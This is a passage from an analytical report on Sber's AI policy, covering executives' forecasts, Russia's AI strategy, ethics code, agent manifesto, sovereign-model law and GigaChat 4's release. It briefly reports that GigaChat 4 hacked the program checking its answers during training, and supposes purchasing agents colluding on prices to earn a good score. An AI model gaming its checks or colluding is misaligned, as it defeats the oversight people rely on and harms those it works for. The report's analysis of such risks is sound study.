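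The chapter on agents in the AI Alliance's own outlook describes collusion and coordinated attacks in such networks as a growing safety problem, because agents now interact on shared internet platforms. Even without goals of their own, two purchasing agents could, for instance, settle on a price that suits neither company if each had learned that a quick agreement earns a good score.

Vedyakhin's best-known example of autonomy is a loan to a company in late 2025, which he told GeekPark was the first Sber had made with software handling everything from application to decision. He acknowledged that an error here costs many times more than one in booking tickets. The loan fits his principle if lending counts as routine, as much of it does for a bank. It fits less well with his condition about reliability statistics. Companies usually take months or years to default, so by July 2026 there could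 have been very little evidence of how well the agent chooses borrowers. Sber's older scoring models have a long record, but lending with no employee involved at any stage was new.

GigaAgent is harder to reconcile with controlled autonomy. The Alliance described it as a "self-developing" agent and let visitors in Shanghai watch it evolve in real time, but did not explain what changes. The agent might keep notes on earlier tasks, rewrite its own instructions, write new tools or retrain its underlying model. Keeping notes is fairly harmless, but retraining can change how the agent behaves across all its tasks. In each case, the statistics Vedyakhin wants to collect describe an earlier version of the agent, and somebody has to decide how much change requires a new test. Sber's Evolution framework, which improves agents automatically, raises the same problem.

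Sber's researchers do not all emphasise control either. In the Shanghai session that Mitchell reported, Semyon Budenny, who heads the development of high-potential AI technologies at Sber, argued for decentralised structures over centralised control. In the long term, he expects autonomous AI to consist of networks of agents that organise themselves, manage their own memory and verify actions. At the same event, Evgeny Burnaev, who directs the AI centre at Skoltech, described agents that explain their decisions and work under human supervision. If agents do most of the checking, their human supervisors depend on the systems they supervise. Budenny was talking about the long term and Vedyakhin about the present, so both could be right, but Vedyakhin did not explain how Sber would get from one to the other.

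The step from "models cannot set their own goals" to "we are not racing for AGI" is also weak. An AI could match people across nearly all mental tasks and still do only what they ask of it. If AGI did require the ability to set goals, a company that wanted AGI would have a reason to work on that ability. The shortage of chips is a simpler explanation for staying out of the race. In June 2026 Gref attributed Russia's lag behind China mainly to a lack of computing capacity, and a company in that position has good reason to prefer competing on useful products to competing on the most powerful model.

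### Gref's forecasts during 2026

On 11 February, Gref told the Public Administration Congress that he saw no banking function that could not become autonomous within five years. "We are moving toward eliminating people from all processes," he said, according to Interfax's *All banking processes could be transferred to AI going forward* (2026). AI already made 99.9% of Sber's decisions about individuals and an average of 75% of those about companies, excluding two products. A decision on a company took five to seven minutes on average.

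He added that losses were 60% lower than in manual processes. Better decisions by the program probably don't explain the whole difference. If the bank automates the standard applications first and leaves the difficult ones to its staff, the automated loans will perform better even if the program is no better than the staff at assessing applications.

In June, Gref said AI was becoming a participant in the economy, solving increasingly complex problems independently. People would set the goals, make the decisions and answer for the outcome, according to www1.ru's *Gref Announces a New Era of Management* (2026). Autonomous loans already depart from this division of roles, because the AI agent makes the decision.

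By September he sounded more careful. At GigaConf he said that agents had been at most 55% accurate a year earlier. They now carried out tasks reliably, he said, but how far to trust them with complex ones was "a big question", and each company had to weigh the risks for itself. He also said that large models had surpassed the best experts in finance but still needed work before a bank could rely on them as it does on conventional systems developed over decades. Prime reported these remarks. In the same speech he said that AI would complement people's abilities and make up for some of the brain's weaknesses, and that no "monster" would replace the human mind.

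Six days later he said AI would not be able to replace company heads within ten years, РИА Новости reported. He told Lenta.ru that AI might eventually completely take over all mathematical logic that people can turn into algorithms.

In October Gref called today's AI "a baby". He said it learns from human language, and therefore from what people already know, and has only a person's intellectual side, without feelings or emotional intelligence (РИА Новости). His account of how AI learns leaves out an important part of how developers now train models. GigaChat 4, for example, also learned from a system that checked its answers, and a model trained this way can find solutions nobody showed it. In the same speech Gref called the speed of AI's development probably one of the biggest challenges of today (Вести).

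On 12 November Gref told investors that AI would gradually take over writing code and developing new products. People would still rethink the business model, work out what clients need and offer them something fundamentally new, so he expected the role of qualified staff to grow (Prime). Two weeks later, at AI Journey, he said that AI had moved from virtual space into the real world and that, by "general estimates", progress had sped up two to three times in 2026. He did not say what those estimates measured (РИА Новости, *Греф отметил прогресс в развитии ИИ в 2026 году*, 2026).

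Most of these statements are compatible. The high percentages in February are largely about credit decisions, an old use of machine learning, while the doubts in September are about agents built on language models. Someone can also believe that agents cannot yet handle complex tasks and still expect them to do so by 2031.

Gref's February and November statements appear to conflict. Understanding what clients need is a banking function in any ordinary sense, yet in November he said people would keep doing it, and he set no time limit. Either he had changed his mind or by "all processes" he had meant only the routine ones. His November distinction is also hard to apply, because AI is to develop new products while people are to offer clients something fundamentally new.

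The claim about faster progress also calls Gref's forecast for company heads into question. If AI is advancing two to three times faster, ten years of progress at the old pace would take about 3.3 to 5 years. Gref made the forecast in late September, when he had presumably already noticed most of the acceleration, so he may have allowed for it, though he has not said so.

### Nuclear comparisons

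Vedyakhin and Gref have both compared AI to nuclear weapons, but they drew different lessons. In November 2025, Vedyakhin told Reuters that AI would give the leading countries as much influence as nuclear weapons do. He said that a new "nuclear club" was forming and that a country either had its own large language model or did not. He counted seven countries with home-grown AI technology and considered it an achievement that Russia was one of them (Bryanski). His concern was that Russia should be in the club, and he argues for sovereign models on the same grounds.

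The comparison with nuclear weapons works for prestige and for dependence on other countries, but it works badly for the technology itself. States guard their weapon designs, while Sber and DeepSeek publish the weights of their models. Even if only countries able to train a model from scratch belong to the club, as Vedyakhin would argue, other countries can still use, alter and study a powerful model. Countries without nuclear weapons can't do the same with a bomb.

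At Sber's business breakfast during the St Petersburg International Economic Forum in June 2026, Gref warned of a "huge risk" that someone would try to use AI to gain a critical lead in military technology, and said that this must not happen under any circumstances. He said the present resembled the time of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The Russian quotation comes from *Herman Gref on AI military applications* on CEOInterviews, a site that collects executives' public remarks.

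He did not name a country in that passage, though at the same event he called the United States the absolute leader in AI. He also did not say how to prevent such a lead. One way would be to catch up, as the Soviet Union did with its own atomic bomb in 1949, and another would be an agreement that limits military AI. His words fit both, though Sber's leaders usually argue for more Russian AI, which suggests the first.

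Neither comparison deals with loss of human control, in which AI systems pursue goals in ways people did not intend and cannot stop or correct. In both, the danger comes from countries using powerful AI that does what its owners want. Gref's remark about the "monster" is closer to the subject, but he was rejecting the idea that AI would replace the human mind. Vedyakhin's controlled autonomy does limit what agents may do, to prevent expensive mistakes.

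His argument about goals may make the problem look more distant than it is. A system can escape control while pursuing a goal that people gave it, if it uses a method they would have forbidden. GigaChat 4 did this on a small scale when it hacked the program that checked its answers in training. Researchers in the AI Alliance do take the subject seriously. The first topic in the outlook's chapter on safety is "alignment", the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

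## Sber's part in Russia's AI ethics code and national strategy

The Russian state made AGI an official research aim in its national AI strategy in October 2019, more than a year before Gref announced an institute to pursue it. Sberbank wrote a draft of the strategy.

### The strategy of 2019 and its revision

Early in 2019 Putin told the government to prepare an AI strategy with Sberbank's participation. Gref presented the bank's draft on 30 May at a meeting that Putin chaired, and Putin approved the final strategy by decree on 10 October. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019).

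The decree does not show which paragraphs came from the bank, but the state made the binding decisions. Putin ordered the government to fund the strategy in the federal budgets for 2020–2030, set up a federal AI project and report to him every year.

The strategy also gives companies a lasting role. Paragraph 54 calls for an association of businesses and research organisations, which the government must involve when it sets targets and proposes amendments. Sberbank, Yandex, Gazprom Neft and three other founders created the AI Alliance in November 2019 to serve as this association, so companies help choose how the strategy measures their own progress.

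Most of the strategy is about catching up. Russia was to have microprocessors as fast and energy-efficient as foreign ones by 2024, but it evidently missed that goal, since Gref was discussing Chinese chips for GigaChat in May 2026. By 2030, Russian developers are to be among the leaders of the world market and the shortage of AI specialists is to be over.

Paragraph 9 describes strong AI as able to solve various problems, think, interact and adapt to changing conditions as a person does. It adds that creating such a system may have negative consequences. Under paragraph 30, basic research must aim at new scientific results, "including the creation of artificial general intelligence". This is a firmer commitment than anything in Sber's business strategies, but nothing in the document measures progress towards AGI. The research indicators for 2024 were articles and citations, registered results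 and practical applications.

The strategy provides for amendments every three years, but Putin signed the major revision only in February 2024, after more than four years. TASS counted about 40 pages of changes, including a passage about new challenges from restrictions imposed by "unfriendly countries". The revision also added definitions of large generative models and strong AI, according to DataGuidance's *Russia*, a note for lawyers. The new definition of strong AI no longer includes thinking, and now requires a system to perform various tasks, interact with people and adapt to changing conditions without human involvement. It does not require human-level performance, so an adaptable system that performs worse than people might qualify.

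The revision also set a target for Russia's supercomputers to reach at least one exaflop (a billion billion operations per second) by 2030, up from 0.073 in 2022. About 1,000 to 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips could provide that much computing power, depending on how precise the calculations have to be. The largest foreign data centres have hundreds of thousands of such chips, so the target is modest for a country that wants to lead in AI.

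### The ethics code

The 2019 strategy also called for ethical rules. The AI Alliance drafted them with the Ministry of Economic Development and the government's Analytical Center, and Sber was among the first companies to sign the resulting AI ethics code in Moscow on 26 October 2021.

The code is voluntary. Its main principles are that human interests come first, people are always responsible for what AI does, companies should use AI where it is beneficial, and developers should be open about what their systems can do and how they can fail. It covers only civilian AI, so it does not address the military race that Gref warned about in June 2026.

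The code recommends human supervision suited to each system's purpose. People should be able to cancel socially or legally significant decisions, and nobody should hand moral choices or responsibility to a machine. A person does not have to make every decision, so Sber's fully automated loan to a company could comply if someone could reverse the decision and the bank answered for it.

The code also covers strong AI. It recommends that developers work together to identify ways of building it and to prevent the threats it could pose, and it puts the use of strong AI under state control. It has no guidance on what developers should do if they find that one of them is close to building it.

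A company applies to join the code and appoints someone responsible for ethics. A commission keeps the register of signatories and oversees the code. It cannot fine anyone, but companies have a reason to sign because the state may take membership into account when it gives support. The commission is not independent of the developers, as its chairman has been Andrey Neznamov, a Sberbank manager who works on AI regulation. In *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025), he and two colleagues from the bank discuss how Russia regulates AI.

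### What Sber published about the safety of GigaChat 4

GigaChat 4's release in November 2026 is a good test of the code. The code recommends that developers assess a system's risks, including the consequences for society, throughout its life, and that a neutral third party take part if the use is critical. Early assessment matters more when a model's weights are open, because Sber cannot recall the copies or stop users from removing the model's refusals.

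Sber published the weights along with a technical report containing test results. The company also disclosed that the model had hacked its checking system during training, which is useful to safety researchers.

Sber's English-language announcement of GigaChat 4, which ITWeb carried, mentions no risk assessment or safety testing. It gives scores for dialogue, general tasks, programming and work as an agent, but not for how often the model refuses dangerous requests or how it behaves when somebody tries to misuse it. Sber may well have run such tests, since a bank is unlikely to offer its clients an untested model.

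A risk assessment should examine the capabilities that Sber advertises. According to the announcement, GigaChat 4 can work in the background for several hours, complete more than a hundred steps and connect to outside services. It also adapted the classic Mario game to run on a Mac, using the cartridge file without the source code. Working out how a finished program functions is legitimate and often useful, but attackers need the same skill to find weaknesses in other people's software.

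The added danger is probably small, because a capable attacker could use DeepSeek's open model, which is much better at long software projects. Sber could have made this argument in a page or two. The release suggests that a signatory can publish one of the world's largest open models without publicly explaining why it considers the model safe.

### The manifesto on AI agents

The day after Sber presented GigaChat 4, Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, and Sber's Kirill Menshov were among the first to sign a manifesto on using AI agents in software development at Sber's conference. The members of the council that wrote the manifesto signed with them, according to Коммерсантъ's *На AI Journey подписали манифест о применении ИИ-агентов в разработке ПО* (2026). Menshov chairs the council. According to CNews, it was formed in 2026, has the digital ministry's support and includes more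 than 70 experts from over 30 companies.

Under the manifesto, a person sets the agent's goal, grants its permissions, accepts the result and can stop the agent at any time. The initials of the manifesto's seven values spell ЧЕЛОВЕК, the Russian word for "human". В городе N's *На AI Journey представили и подписали Манифест «ЧЕЛОВЕК»* (2026) lists all seven. Each value ranks one thing above another, as in the Agile Manifesto, a 2001 statement by programmers. For example, personal responsibility comes before the agent's autonomy, a trusted environment before the strongest model, and built-in checks before checks after the fact. The council may reword the values in later editions, but the principle that a person owns the work is permanent.

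An engineer joins by applying the values. A company must also be ready to use common terms and metrics and to follow four principles, which concern the origin of changes, the agent's authority, verification and security, and measurable results. These requirements are more concrete than the ethics code. If companies record which changes came from an agent and what it had permission to do, they can trace a fault to its source. But neither account names anyone who will check that companies keep these records.

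Menshov had said in October that each company was deciding for itself what to entrust to an agent, how to check the results and when a person should stay involved, according to Monavista's *Совет по генеративной разработке ПО определил ключевые направления работы* (2026). Common rules would help with this problem. However, the right to stop an agent offers less protection than it seems to if the agent works in the background for hours and nobody is watching. The manifesto also covers only software development, so it does not apply to Sber's agents that lend money or negotiate with suppliers.

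### Light rules and sovereign models

Vedyakhin has argued against restricting AI early. In a December 2024 Reuters interview, published by Inside Telecom as *Russia Will Boost AI Clout Despite West's Sanctions*, he said that China and especially Europe were losing their advantage through excessive regulation, and that Russia might start losing the race "as soon as bans appear". He added that in Russia "people are not punished for experimenting", and that mistakes were not something terrible with serious consequences. Paragraph 48 of the 2019 strategy contains a similar warning that excessive regulation might significantly slow development.

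The argument is reasonable for experiments inside a company, where somebody can correct a mistake before it hurts anyone. It is weaker for products that millions of people use, and Vedyakhin himself justified "controlled autonomy" in July 2026 on the grounds that some mistakes are too serious to risk. China is also a poor example for him, because it has had binding rules for public generative AI services since 2023 and its developers are still ahead of Sber. Lighter rules would also not fix Russia's shortage of computing capacity.

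His other main argument is that a country needs its own model to be sovereign. At a forum in Vladivostok he said that a national model must understand the country's language, dialects and culture, and that no global model understands them. He called ChatGPT a good model whose values are "different from traditional ones", according to TASS's *Country cannot achieve sovereignty without its own AI model*.

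The part about culture is easy to test. Vedyakhin said that a typical Western model, asked for a picture of the Russian salad "herring under a fur coat", draws a fish wearing a coat. Such mistakes do happen, but better training data can fix them. Foreign developers can get Russian data too, and Claude's narrow lead over GigaChat 2 Max on the MERA benchmark suggests that they do. The part about values is harder to test, because every model reflects its developers' choices and the dispute is over who should make them.

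In July 2026 the state gave itself much of that power. The lower house of parliament passed Russia's first federal AI law on 8 July, the upper house approved it on 17 July, and Вести reported Putin's signature on 26 July. The law covers models with at least a billion parameters, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026).

The law creates two privileged categories, "sovereign" and "national" models. A national model may contain open foreign components, but a sovereign model may contain only Russian ones, according to Российская газета's *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* (2026). To get either status, a model must pass a check that it conforms to Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values", under a procedure that the government sets. A user's summary on the Russian programmers' site LINUX.ORG.RU quotes the relevant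 articles and notes that only developers of these models may train on copyrighted works without the owners' permission.

While the bill was still in preparation, Antipov reported that, according to sources, Sber's model fitted the sovereign category and Yandex's fitted the national one. Whether Sber's model qualifies as sovereign will depend on what counts as a component, because Sber trained its own weights but borrowed some methods from abroad. If published ideas count, no modern language model is sovereign. If only code and weights count, Sber has a good case for GigaChat 4, but it would still have to show that it controls every stage of development and can reproduce it.

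### Objections and the offer to the Global South

The requirement to conform to Russian law limits a model's answers about politics. Since March 2022, Russian courts have been able to imprison people for up to 15 years for spreading "false information" about the army, and they have used this power against people whose accounts of the war contradict the official one. A model that meets the requirement can hardly answer questions about the war freely. Vedyakhin is right that ChatGPT has values of its own, but a person who dislikes them can use another model. Russian civil servants may not have that choice, because the law lets the government decide where only sovereign or national models may be used.

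A sovereign model also risks losing outside scrutiny. Sanctions increase that risk because an American testing organisation needs a licence to provide a service to Sberbank. Sber has partly addressed this by publishing the weights of its flagship model, so researchers elsewhere can test it. But they cannot examine all of its training data or the versions that the bank and the state run internally.

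The objection that Sber shapes its own rules is harder to answer. The bank drafted the strategy, helps to run the Alliance behind the ethics code, and chairs the council behind the manifesto. Governments everywhere consult large developers, who understand the technology best, and Sber did not dictate the law alone. Antipov reports that Rosneft, MegaFon, Wildberries and other companies opposed an earlier version that limited sovereign and national models to Russian training data. They warned that it would raise the cost of introducing AI by 20–40%, and the government dropped the requirement, which also helped Sber. But all these companies wanted looser rules, and nobody with comparable influence seems to have argued for stricter safety testing. The state, which could have done so, is Sber's majority owner.

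Sber now offers sovereign AI to other countries. In June 2026 Vedyakhin told Reuters that there was significant demand from states of the Global South that want their own AI but cannot afford to develop it. He named Latin America, Africa, Asia and Oceania. He said such a model would at first be slower and less clever than those of Anthropic or DeepSeek, "but it will align with your values". The Reuters report names no country that had accepted the offer.

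By his own definition, a country that took a finished model from Sber would not become sovereign. It would depend on a Russian bank instead of an American company, and the sanctions on that bank also threaten its foreign partners. The open release of GigaChat 4 improves the offer, because a country can now run the model on its own computers and retrain it without permission. But it can do the same with DeepSeek's models, which are mostly stronger, so Sber would have to win customers by helping them train on local material, or through politics.

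### Grigorenko's move from the government to Sber

Dmitry Grigorenko became deputy prime minister and head of the government's staff in January 2020, and later took on digital policy too. He was the senior official in charge of the AI bill. In June 2026 the government replaced a 21-article draft on regulating AI in general with a 13-article draft on supporting large models. Grigorenko said he expected to submit the new draft to parliament by the end of the month.

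Putin released Dmitry Grigorenko from the government on 22 October, less than three months after signing the law. That day Sber announced that it would nominate him as a deputy chairman of its executive board. РИА Новости reported that he would be responsible for strategic projects, including relations with the federal and regional governments and the use of AI in the public sector. Sber's supervisory board approved him on 10 November, with all 11 participating members in favour. The bank then had to ask the central bank for its consent, according to Эксперт's *Набсовет Сбербанка одобрил назначение Дмитрия Григоренко зампредом правления* (2026). Until the government reshuffle, Grigorenko had also chaired the supervisory board of VTB, another large state bank and a rival of Sber.

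Such moves are common in Russia. Gref made one himself, and Olga Golodets, another former deputy prime minister, has handled Sber's relations with the state since 2020, according to Sostav's *Сбербанк подтвердил будущее назначение Дмитрия Григоренко зампредом правления* (2026). Gref said that Grigorenko would strengthen the group and its dialogue with the state. There is no evidence that Grigorenko wrote the law to suit a future employer, but he knows the ministries that will apply it, and the company he is to represent could gain a great deal from how they apply it.

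Much of the law still depends on government decisions, including how to check a model's values and which organisations must use Russian models. The law's first provisions were due to take effect in September 2026 and others on 1 March 2027, according to Известия's *Госдума приняла закон о регулировании ИИ-технологий* (2026). On 27 November Ведомости reported that the digital ministry and IT industry specialists had drafted a package of documents on regulating and developing large models. Where the new rules will forbid non-Russian models, organisations already using them may keep them until September 2032. How quickly the public sector becomes a captive market for GigaChat therefore depends partly on the rules for new purchases. Grigorenko's job at Sber covers that market.
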